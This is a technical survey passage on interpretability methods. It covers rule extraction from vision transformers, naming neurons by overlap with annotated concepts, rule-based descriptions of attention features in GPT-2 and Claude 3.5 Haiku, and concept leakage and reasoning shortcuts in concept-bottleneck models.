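The baseline is the same transformer with its final classifier, trained on the same photographs with the standard classification loss. NeSyViT differs from it in the new layer, the new loss and the rules, but Padalkar and Gupta did not test these changes separately. Comparing the rules with a linear classifier on the 128 neurons, before and after rounding, would have shown how much the rules contribute.

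Even without that test, the rules are unlikely to be the source of the gain. They receive only the rounded neuron values and can't restore information that the layer has lost. Since the rules reach 94% on ten rooms with about a dozen neurons, the on/off values must already separate the rooms that well. For three rooms, a linear classifier can give the same answer as the program whenever a rule applies. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the rounded values in the order of the rules, it can use the scores $4a$ for bedroom, $2 - 2b$ for bathroom and $c$ for kitchen. The gain almost certainly comes from the retraining, although 18 points on ten rooms is large for a change of loss, and the paper doesn't examine which part of the loss produced it.

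The retraining also changes what the rules explain. NeSyFOLD's rules describe a network that existed before them, so their fidelity to it can be tested. They agreed with that network on 80% of images on average, but on only 49% for ten rooms. In NeSyViT the program is the classifier, so it reproduces the system's decisions by construction, but it doesn't explain the standard transformer. The two have accuracies of 94% and 76% on ten rooms, so they must disagree on at least 18% of the photographs.

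### Naming a neuron by overlap

To name a neuron, Padalkar and Gupta take the ten images that activate it most strongly and draw an attention-based heat map over each. They compare the highlighted areas with masks in which annotators labelled every pixel, for example as "bed" or "sink". The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

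They describe their measure as IoU but took the naming algorithm from NeSyFOLD, which divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone and so favours large objects. Suppose a neuron highlights 100 pixels, 60 of them on a wall of 2,000 pixels and 40 covering the whole of a small mirror. NeSyFOLD's formula gives the wall 0.60 and the mirror 0.40, so the neuron is named "wall". True IoU gives the wall 60/2,040 ≈ 0.03 and the mirror 40/100 = 0.40. This may be why the program for ten rooms identifies kitchens by a neuron named "floor".

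NeSyFOLD's algorithm also adds to a neuron's name every concept whose score is within a set margin of the highest score. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and a margin of 0.1, the name is "cabinets1_door1". A name with several parts lists concepts that each match the neuron well, but nobody has checked how well they match it together.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, score the whole combination. They search for a formula whose terms are annotated concepts and whose area overlaps most with the neuron's activity. For instance, suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels:

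| Formula | Pixels covered | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 300 | 60 | 60/340 = 0.18 |
| water OR river | 350 | 80 | 80/370 = 0.22 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 200 | 75 | 75/225 = 0.33 |

Adding "river" covers more of the neuron's activity. Excluding blue areas loses five shared pixels but removes 145 where the neuron was inactive. Trying all formulas would take too long, so the search keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends each with one more concept.

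Mu and Andreas applied this to the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. A formula with three concepts reached 0.12 and one with ten reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, so "bullring" would have been a poor name for the neuron.

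Formulas match neurons better than single concepts do, but the match is still loose. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For two areas of equal size, an IoU of 0.1 means that only 18% of each area overlaps the other. In a sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, so even convolutional filters are often not clean concept detectors. Formulas can also use only the concepts labeled in the data set. One neuron apparently responded to vertical rails, which had no label, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

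### Correct decisions with wrong names

A program's accuracy doesn't show whether its names are correct, because swapping "bed" and "refrigerator" throughout the program would leave every decision unchanged. *ERIC* concludes that a logic program can work with a network's filters as symbols "regardless of their labels". Showing that the names are correct therefore requires separate evidence, which is weak for NeSyViT.

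Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names are misleading. They found that one of the three neurons in the program for three rooms consistently responded to beds in bedrooms, while the other two responded to mixed features. They recommend that users inspect the heat maps of the few neurons in a program, and they plan to try naming neurons with a language model that can read images.

The preprint's appendix contains clearer failures. A different program for the same three rooms begins with the rule "bedroom if NOT shower screen". Kitchens don't have shower screens either, so if the neuron's name were right, this rule would classify nearly every kitchen as a bedroom. Accuracy could then not exceed about two thirds, but Padalkar and Gupta report 99%, so the neuron must respond to something else. In such cases high accuracy can show that a name is wrong, but it can't confirm that a name is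 correct.

The program for ten rooms has two neurons named after beds. If only "bed1" is on, the room is a bedroom. If both are on and no other rule applies first, it is a home office. If "bed2" is on without "bed1", it can be a waiting room. These rules may work well as a code for the ten classes, but someone who took the names literally would be misled about how the network recognises an office.

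Padalkar and colleagues checked NeSyFOLD's names by eye, using test images that the program had classified correctly. They counted a name as right if at least one of its concepts was visible in the highlighted area, so names with more parts had more chances to match and did better.

Even the neuron that consistently highlights beds might not detect them. The images that activate it most strongly are bedrooms, where a bed is usually the largest object, so a bedroom detector would produce much the same maps. *SALVE* (2025) has the same ambiguity with a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer. It found strongly class-specific features, and the map for one of them covers a church building, but "church" was also the class. To tell whether a feature detects the object or the class, a researcher would need photographs that show one without the other, such as a bed in a furniture shop or a bedroom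 with the bed out of frame.

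## Describing attention in language models by rules

NeSyViT retrains a network until its neurons are nearly on or off before extracting rules. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that nobody designed to be explainable. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights explain a prediction, while Friedman and colleagues look for rules that explain the weights themselves and what each head does with them.

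### Features of a head's output

At every token, a head of GPT-2 small outputs a vector of 64 numbers with no names. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector $y$ as a few active features out of many:

$$f_j(y) = \max(0,\; u_j \cdot y + b_j), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_j f_j(y)\, d_j.$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and the bias $b_j$ sets how strong the signal must be before the feature becomes active. Training adjusts the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. It usually minimises the squared difference between $y$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}$, plus a penalty on the sum of all activations. The penalty keeps most features at 0, while the reconstruction term stops the autoencoder from discarding information.

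Friedman and colleagues followed the set-up of *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained one autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. But they trained one per head, each with 2,048 features, on 2 billion tokens of web text split into 64-token sequences.

Researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. For one feature in the first layer, those texts contain web addresses such as "http://video.cnbc.com", so a reader would conclude that it detects the end of an address. But the word "twitter" in the address suppresses the feature. Readers can't learn this from these texts, because they include no examples where the feature is suppressed. Two readers may also describe the same texts differently.

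### How features interact through attention

To get beyond such lists, Friedman and colleagues write the output feature in terms of features of the head's input. They took the input features from an existing autoencoder with 24,576 of them, so the vector at position $i$ is roughly $x_i = \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, d_k$. The head's output at the current position $t$ is a weighted average of the earlier and current positions, $y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} W_V x_i$. Inserting the first expression into the second gives the signal that the output feature receives:

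$$u \cdot y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, v_k, \qquad v_k = u \cdot W_V d_k.$$

The value score $v_k$ states how much input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention weights $a_{ti}$ come from a softmax over the scores

$$e_{ti} = \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, m_{qk}, \qquad m_{qk} = (W_Q d_q) \cdot (W_K d_k),$$

where $m_{qk}$ measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to a token with feature $k$. Both $v_k$ and $m_{qk}$ depend only on trained weights, so they are the same for every text. The text determines which features are active.

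If an input feature has a high value score and also attracts attention, it produces a skip-gram rule, in which an earlier token and the current token together activate the output feature, regardless of the tokens between them. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "If … then". Its value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score between "then" and "If" is 0.132.

An absence rule describes a token that suppresses the feature, as "twitter" does. The softmax can produce this effect even if the token contributes almost nothing itself. Suppose the current token is "com", "://" has a value of 1, "twitter" has a value of −0.05, and all other tokens have a value of 0. With invented attention scores, and two further tokens that score 0, the head computes:

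| Site name in the address | Score of "://" | Score of the site name | Weight on "://" | Weight on the site name | Signal to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cnbc | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| twitter | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

With a bias of −0.3, the feature is active for the first address and inactive for the second. Only 0.03 of the 0.49 drop comes from the negative value of "twitter". The rest occurs because "twitter" takes attention away from "://". The real feature seems to work similarly, with value scores of 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", and attention scores of 0.079 and 0.097, respectively.

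The softmax also produces counting rules. Suppose the marker at the start of a text has a score of 3 and a value of 0, while each "games" has a score of 1 and a value of 1. One "games" then produces a signal of 0.12, two produce 0.21 and four produce 0.35, so a feature with a bias of −0.2 activates only if "games" occurs at least twice. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that is more active when "games" is repeated. In their four printed examples, its activation is 0.79 with four occurrences, 0.63 with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 with two. They found only a few such features and did not measure how common they are.

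### Extracting and testing the rules

With 24,576 input features there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. The extraction narrows them down in three steps:

1. Take the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, take the 100 features of the current token with the highest attention scores, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on example texts how strongly a small change in the pair's attention score would change the output feature.

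Joining the top pairs with OR gives a formula in disjunctive normal form with two terms per clause. The formula predicts that the output feature is active if at least one pair is present.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on 100 features per head, or 14,400 in total. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. They plot the precision and recall of the predictions without giving figures, and call the approximation relatively good. Ranking pairs by their effect on the output found more of the active cases with fewer pairs, but also produced more false positives. In higher layers, the predictions were worse and needed more pairs.

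The test is lenient because it compares the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts where it is inactive. The current token in a random text is rarely "then", so a rule that checked only for "then" would probably do almost as well as "If … then". Random texts will also seldom contain the pair together with a suppressing word, so ignoring absence rules has little effect on the score. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision. They also count precision as 1 when a rule never predicts activity, which may make short lists look better than they are.

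The paper estimates how common absence rules are by taking the top pair for each feature and looking for a distractor, an input feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. It gives inconsistent figures for how often one was found: over a fourth of first-layer features in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority of skip-gram features in the results section. Distractors become more common in higher layers.

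These counts are based only on the weights, so they include distractors that rarely appear with the pair. In actual texts, 5% to 25% of examples with the pair also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added the distractor to texts that activated the feature. Average activation fell with each added copy but stayed at roughly 0.3 or above, so the distractor usually weakened the feature without switching it off. However, any added word takes some attention from the others, and the plot doesn't compare distractors with neutral words.

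### Can a person use a hundred rules?

A hundred pairs contain 200 terms, far above the limit of nine that Barbiero and colleagues set for laypeople. The whole model's 144 autoencoders have about 295,000 features, and describing them all would take up to 29 million pairs. That list is too long for anyone to read, although a program could search it for a particular word.

The list of rules for one first-layer feature pairs "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with words such as "cruise", "accelerate" and "seat". Friedman and colleagues consider it relatively simple to understand despite its length, because the pairs do not interact and a reader can check each one separately. That is fair for skip-grams, but distractors interact with every pair through the softmax. A reader who summarises the list as "words about driving" is also making the kind of subjective judgement that the rules were meant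 to replace.

Some entries are also hard to interpret. In the "If … then" feature, the second-ranked key is "Both". Its listed partners are "én" and what appear to be positions 69 and 81, which are past the end of a 64-token test text.

The larger gap is on the right-hand side of the rules. Friedman and colleagues introduce the idea with an example in which a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English". The extracted rules instead end in an output feature with no formal description, so someone still has to find out which next words it makes more likely. Above the first layer, the input features no longer correspond to single tokens. Rules from lower layers could replace them, but the formulas would keep growing and would ignore the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector between the attention layers.

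Friedman and colleagues present the work as initial steps. They think simple rules approximate some features reasonably well, but other features are hard to describe concisely. They suggest learning the input and output features together so that fewer pairs are needed.

Changing the language model could also help. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions. That should make individual predictions easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the rules for a feature get shorter.

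### Tracing attention one prompt at a time

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) applied the same decomposition of attention scores to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier method drew graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt, but treated the attention weights as fixed. When a text mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt", the graph showed that Haiku answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

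The new method lists the terms $f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, m_{qk}$ for two tokens, largest first. For the relevant heads, the lists suggest that the second "Aunt" attends to any name and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" in between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, only when computing attention. Haiku then stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

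The researchers also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. The features for "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention between the two words in a group of heads that led to the answer "Yes", and lowered it in a group that led to "No". With "red" in place of "yellow", these effects were reversed. When the researchers weakened the "yellow" feature and added a "red" one for these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is much like two skip-gram rules, "banana … yellow → plausible" and "banana … red → implausible". The intervention is stronger evidence than a prediction of when a feature is active.

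But each list explains an attention score, not an attention weight. In the invented web addresses above, the score of "://" is 2 both times, and the list for "twitter" explains why the weight of "://" drops. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the lists for all tokens, but they can't automatically find the important suppressing tokens. Friedman and colleagues can search for distractors automatically, but only for one pair per feature. Friedman and colleagues call the two approaches complementary because the first explains single prompts and theirs aims at rules for all texts.

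### Larger models in 2026

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for checking what an attention head does across many kinds of text. Its case studies still use Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the published demonstration covers all heads of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model.

A rule inferred from single prompts can fail, as one attention head in Haiku shows. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the later token to the earlier one. When Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the feature lists for individual years suggest a rule that covers the whole range. The same head also connects pieces of long words and compares line breaks, so even a correct rule for years would describe only part of what it does.

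Another head seems to detect places that don't belong together. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A rule over tokens would be "a … Ivory" here, which doesn't show the mismatch between Zambia and Ivory Coast.

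Luger and colleagues have so far examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss any rule that depends on competition among several tokens. They also say that researchers don't yet know how to break an attention layer into single-purpose features, although they can do this imperfectly for feed-forward layers.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by replacing an attention layer with many small heads, few of which are active at once. They have applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B. Performance dropped when they gave the heads fewer dimensions for matching tokens, which suggests that one pair of features is often too simple to explain why a head attends to a particular token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs with such heads for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

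The broadest attempt at readable descriptions uses short programs instead of rules over features. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of a head's attention weights and had it write a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. They collected 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, the largest of which was Llama-3B. They scored each program by summing the smaller of the predicted and real weights over all token pairs, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. For Llama-3B, the best program for each head scored 79% on average. For GPT-2 small, the average is 69% in the main text and 61% in the appendix.

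A simple program can score highly. Many heads in these models attend mainly to the first token, and if a head puts 0.9 of its weight there, a program that always chooses the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head.

Hayes and colleagues also used the programs to replace the attention weights of heads in the models. The original network still determined what information each head passed on from the tokens it attended to. With up to 30–40% of the heads replaced this way, accuracy on question-answering tests did not fall significantly. But in GPT-2, deleting the same heads preserved accuracy about equally well until roughly half of them were gone, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the programs capture what the heads do. Predicting ordinary text is a more sensitive test,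 and there the programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

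## Whether the concepts mean what their names say

A rule such as "blue nape AND grey bill" is informative only if the number called "blue nape" measures blue napes. This commonly fails in two ways. In leakage, the number tracks the concept but also carries other information, often about the class. In a reasoning shortcut, the number represents a different concept, but the model's final answers are still right. Neither problem can be detected from the model's accuracy.

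### How a concept value can carry the class

Suppose a model has to tell male Painted Buntings from male Indigo Buntings using only the concept "blue nape". Males of both species have blue napes, so the concept's true value is 1 for every photograph and contains no information about the species. But the concept encoder has learned to output 0.9 for Painted Buntings and 0.6 for Indigo Buntings. The task predictor uses this output $c$ to compute the probability of a Painted Bunting as $\sigma(20(c - 0.75))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

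| Photograph | True value | Value used | Probability of Painted Bunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted Bunting | 1 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Indigo Bunting | 1 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Indigo Bunting, corrected by a user | 1 | 1.0 | 99% |

Both predicted values round to 1, so the encoder gets every concept right, and the predictor gets every species right. The explanation "Painted Bunting because of the blue nape" is still misleading, because the answer depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. The last row shows that a user who intervenes by entering the true value turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

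Joint training encourages such codes. On CUB, Koh and colleagues gave the concept error a weight of 0.01. Outputting 0.6 for a concept that is present adds $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ to the concept error, or 0.005 after weighting, while telling the two species apart cuts the classification error from 0.69 to 0.05.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of leakage, which is about the task, from interconcept leakage, where the value for one concept also encodes information about another. Both are differences in mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. If the two buntings are equally common, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species and the predicted value gives 1 bit.

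### The first evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (May 2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues returned to the task of grading arthritis from knee X-rays and trained models with only one of the ten concepts. They compared these models with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. A model that uses the concept as intended should do no better than the oracle.

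With each concept alone, the joint model's typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. Its error with only the tenth concept was 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten, so that concept's neuron must have carried far more information than the concept it was named after.

Sequential training doesn't use the grades to train the encoder, and Margeloiu and colleagues found that the sequential model performed about as well as the oracle. Still, it matched or slightly beat the oracle on all ten concepts, which hints at some leakage. A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models leak too. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining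 image, so a second network that uses them to tell odd from even digits should be right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The encoder outputs a low value for every image, but how low depends on the image. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they vary most, and those positions are enough to classify 86% of the digits correctly as odd or even. The encoder wasn't trained to convey this information, but its graded values reflect how far each image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and the second network can use that.

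In another experiment, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of the numbers. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the class in half of the cases. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept neurons predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a free neuron for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the neuron often represented something else.

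Independent training uses the same encoder as sequential training, so its concept values contain the same extra information. But its predictor learns from the true concept labels, so it can't learn to use that information. This may be why Margeloiu and colleagues found independent training the most trustworthy of the three methods.

### Species labels on individual photographs

Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for models trained on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, in independently trained models as well as jointly trained ones. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill highlighted similar regions of a sparrow. Saliency maps are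 imperfect evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

A simpler explanation is that the majority vote by Koh and colleagues gives every photograph of a species the same labels, regardless of what is visible. A Painted Bunting photographed from the front is labelled "blue nape" even though its nape is hidden. An encoder can match this label only by recognising the species from other parts of the bird and then outputting that species' attributes, and training rewards it for doing so.

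This flaw affects most of the CUB results in the literature. High concept accuracy may mean that a model recognises species well, and a simulated user who "corrects" a concept supplies a fact about the species rather than the photograph. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that researchers should also test these models with labels for individual images, where annotators mark a concept only if they can see it. Such labels would not end leakage, though, since the joint model also leaked on the X-rays, which were labelled image by image.

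### Rounding and its price

Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 removes the code in the bunting example, because 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the class. A model with graded values was still highly accurate, which was only possible through leakage. With rounded values, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected without leakage.

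*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that models with rounded concepts cannot leak by definition, provided the encoder learns the concepts without seeing the task. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about handwritten digits. Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but a hundred concepts can still carry a hundred bits. A rounded value that is always correct contains no information beyond the concept itself, but real encoders make mistakes, and the mistakes can depend on the class. If an encoder misses the blue nape mainly on Indigo Buntings, a 0 for that concept is evidence for that species.

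In the LogicCBM experiments, the bottleneck with rounded concepts was about twelve points less accurate on CUB than the plain one. Some of the lost accuracy had probably depended on leakage. The rest is a real loss, because rounding also discards how blue a nape is and how confident the encoder's prediction was.

Leakage gets worse when a model has many concepts and takes their values from CLIP. Such a model represents an image by a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers and scores each concept by multiplying $z$ with the concept's vector. If there are $d$ concepts and their vectors point in sufficiently different directions, the scores determine $z$ completely, so a linear layer on the scores can compute anything a linear layer on $z$ could, whatever the concepts are called. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites earlier findings that even random concepts keep accuracy high in this situation,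 and describes how a model might recognise cats by vehicle concepts such as "doors". To reduce leakage, it uses a decision tree in which each branching point uses only a few relevant concepts. It reports the same accuracy as ordinary bottlenecks and less benefit from random concepts.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Rounding doesn't prevent reasoning shortcuts, because a concept's values can be exactly 0 or 1 and still be wrong. Suppose the training images in the even/odd digit task are labelled only as even or odd. If the network classifies every 2 as a "four" and every 4 as a "two", the rule "zero OR two OR four OR six OR eight" still gives the right answer for every image.

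Any relabelling that keeps even digits even and odd digits odd works equally well. There are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the five even names and 120 ways to rearrange the odd ones, so 120 × 120 = 14,400 relabellings give perfect answers, but only one of them names every digit correctly. The rule that the entropy-based network extracts for even digits would be just as accurate under any of them.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, made this kind of counting general. They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. Let $\alpha$ map each true combination of concepts $g$ to the combination the network reports, and let $\beta$ be the rule. When the rule fully determines the answer, the number of assignments that fit perfectly is

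$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data}\big\}.$$

All but one of these are shortcuts. For the even/odd task, the sum is larger than 14,400 because the network may also give several digits the same name. Each of the ten digits then has five acceptable names, which makes $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, assignments. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that this number grows rapidly as more concept combinations share an answer. The number depends only on the task, so every system that uses the same rule faces the same shortcuts.

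Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

They trace shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the combinations that occur in the data, the training objective and the design of the encoder. A task with three yes-or-no images, where the answer is true when exactly one or all three are "yes", shows how much the encoder matters. A network that reads all three images together can replace each of the eight combinations with any of the four that have the same answer, which allows $4^8 = 65{,}536$ assignments. If one small encoder reads each image separately, it can only keep "yes" and "no", swap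 them, or always give the same output. Only keeping them gives the right answers, so no shortcut remains. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that DeepProbLog, which is given its rule in advance, learned wrong concepts on a three-bit task of this kind.

### When the network also learns the rule

Most systems in this field learn the rule as well as the concepts, which leaves more room for error. A model can get the training answers right even though its concepts, its rule or both are wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. Its example is the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. For digits from 0 to 4, the paper counts 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the network learns it.

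They also prove when the right solution is guaranteed. Suppose that the image determines the concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and spreading probability over several combinations of concepts never makes the predictor more confident. If the task also has no joint shortcuts in which each combination always maps to the same output, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. The concepts may still differ in order and name, so a person has to work out which is which.

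Adding two digits meets this condition. A sum of 0 can only come from 0 + 0, which identifies the zeros. A sum of 1 then identifies the ones, and so on. The table compares this task with two that have shortcuts. None of the models received concept labels, and Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible before scoring them.

| Task | Rule | F1 score for answers | F1 score for concepts |
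|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Given (DeepProbLog) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum of two digits | Learned (bottleneck model) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd? | Given (DeepProbLog) | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Is the sum odd? | Learned (bottleneck model) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Classes of CLEVR scenes | Given (DeepProbLog) | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Classes of CLEVR scenes | Learned (bottleneck model) | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The favourable matching would have given a high score to a network that only swapped the names of digits. The low scores therefore mean the networks merged digits, which is simpler and is enough to tell odd sums from even ones.

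The theorem covers models that fit the data perfectly. Applying it requires knowing the true concepts and which combinations of them occur, so nobody can carry out the count for bird species or diseases. The theorem is most useful as a warning about tasks like even/odd, where the answer clearly doesn't determine the concepts.

### Labels and separate encoders as remedies

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. In the even/odd task, labelling only the zeros and ones leaves 4! × 4! = 576 relabellings, if different digits must keep different names. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs fewer labels because it compares each image with a few labelled examples. If images of the same concept lie close together in the network's internal representation, this method removes as many shortcuts as dense labelling.

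Bortolotti and colleagues tested full concept labels on a biased version of the odd-sum task. The training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one, so a network could learn to subtract the second digit's parity from the first's. The last column shows the F1 score on the missing pairs.

| Training labels | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers and concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
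| Answers, concepts and direct training of the rule on true concepts | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Correct concepts do not guarantee a correct rule. Even with all the labels, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when given the true concepts, and this score varied widely between runs. Similarly, the object tables in CLEVR-Hans did not stop a model from relying on the colour grey.

Remedies without labels did much worse on the unbiased task. Making the network reconstruct its input, or spread its predictions evenly over the concepts, improved neither the concepts nor the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, did stop digits from merging. Ruling out such merging in the even/odd task cuts the number of possible assignments from 9.8 million to 14,400, still far more than one. Bortolotti and colleagues passed each digit separately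 through a shared encoder in all experiments, so separate encoding wasn't enough either.

### Restricting the image region and showing examples

Another remedy is to restrict which part of the image a concept may use. Part-factorized attention does this for birds, but only after patches have exchanged information inside a vision transformer. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, instead divide the image into parts first and predict each part's concepts with the rest of the image blacked out, so the hidden pixels cannot affect those predictions. How useful this is depends on how the image is divided. On CUB, they treated the whole photograph as one part, so the prediction for "wing colour" can still depend on the legs.

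Their main idea is to tie every concept to pictures. The model learns a fixed number of prototypes, each of which has an image and a list of concepts. For a new image part $x$, the model computes its similarity to every prototype, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights $q_j$. The probability of concept $l$ is

$$p(c_l \mid x) = \sum_j q_j\, \pi_{jl},$$

where $\pi_{jl}$ is the probability of the concept for prototype $j$. Suppose a part gets a weight of 0.9 for a small metal sphere and 0.1 for a small rubber cube, and the two prototypes have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.03 for "metal". The result is 0.885, which the model rounds to 1 before predicting the class.

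Two steps keep each prototype consistent with the picture that represents it. The model converts each prototype into an image and back before using it, so the prototype can't contain anything that its image lacks. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real image. A user can then read the meaning of a concept as a rule of its own, such as "red" is active if a part looks like this picture OR that one.

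| Data set | Concept accuracy, bottleneck | Concept accuracy, prototypes | Task accuracy, bottleneck | Task accuracy, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| CelebA | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| CUB | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

The prototypes also make some errors easy to repair. After training on digits with noisy concept labels, some prototypes showed one digit but were labeled as another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and renaming them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

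This is the most direct check on concept names among these remedies, but it is incomplete. A user can see that the prototype for "brown hair" shows brown hair, but not whether the network finds a new face similar to it because of the hair, the lighting or the pose. Using more prototypes improves accuracy, but they take longer to check.

### Names supplied by other models

Many recent systems get their concept labels from CLIP or similar models rather than from people. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examines three such systems on three data sets. Two use CLIP scores, and the third uses an object detector that accepts text. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers gave every system the human annotators' list of concepts.

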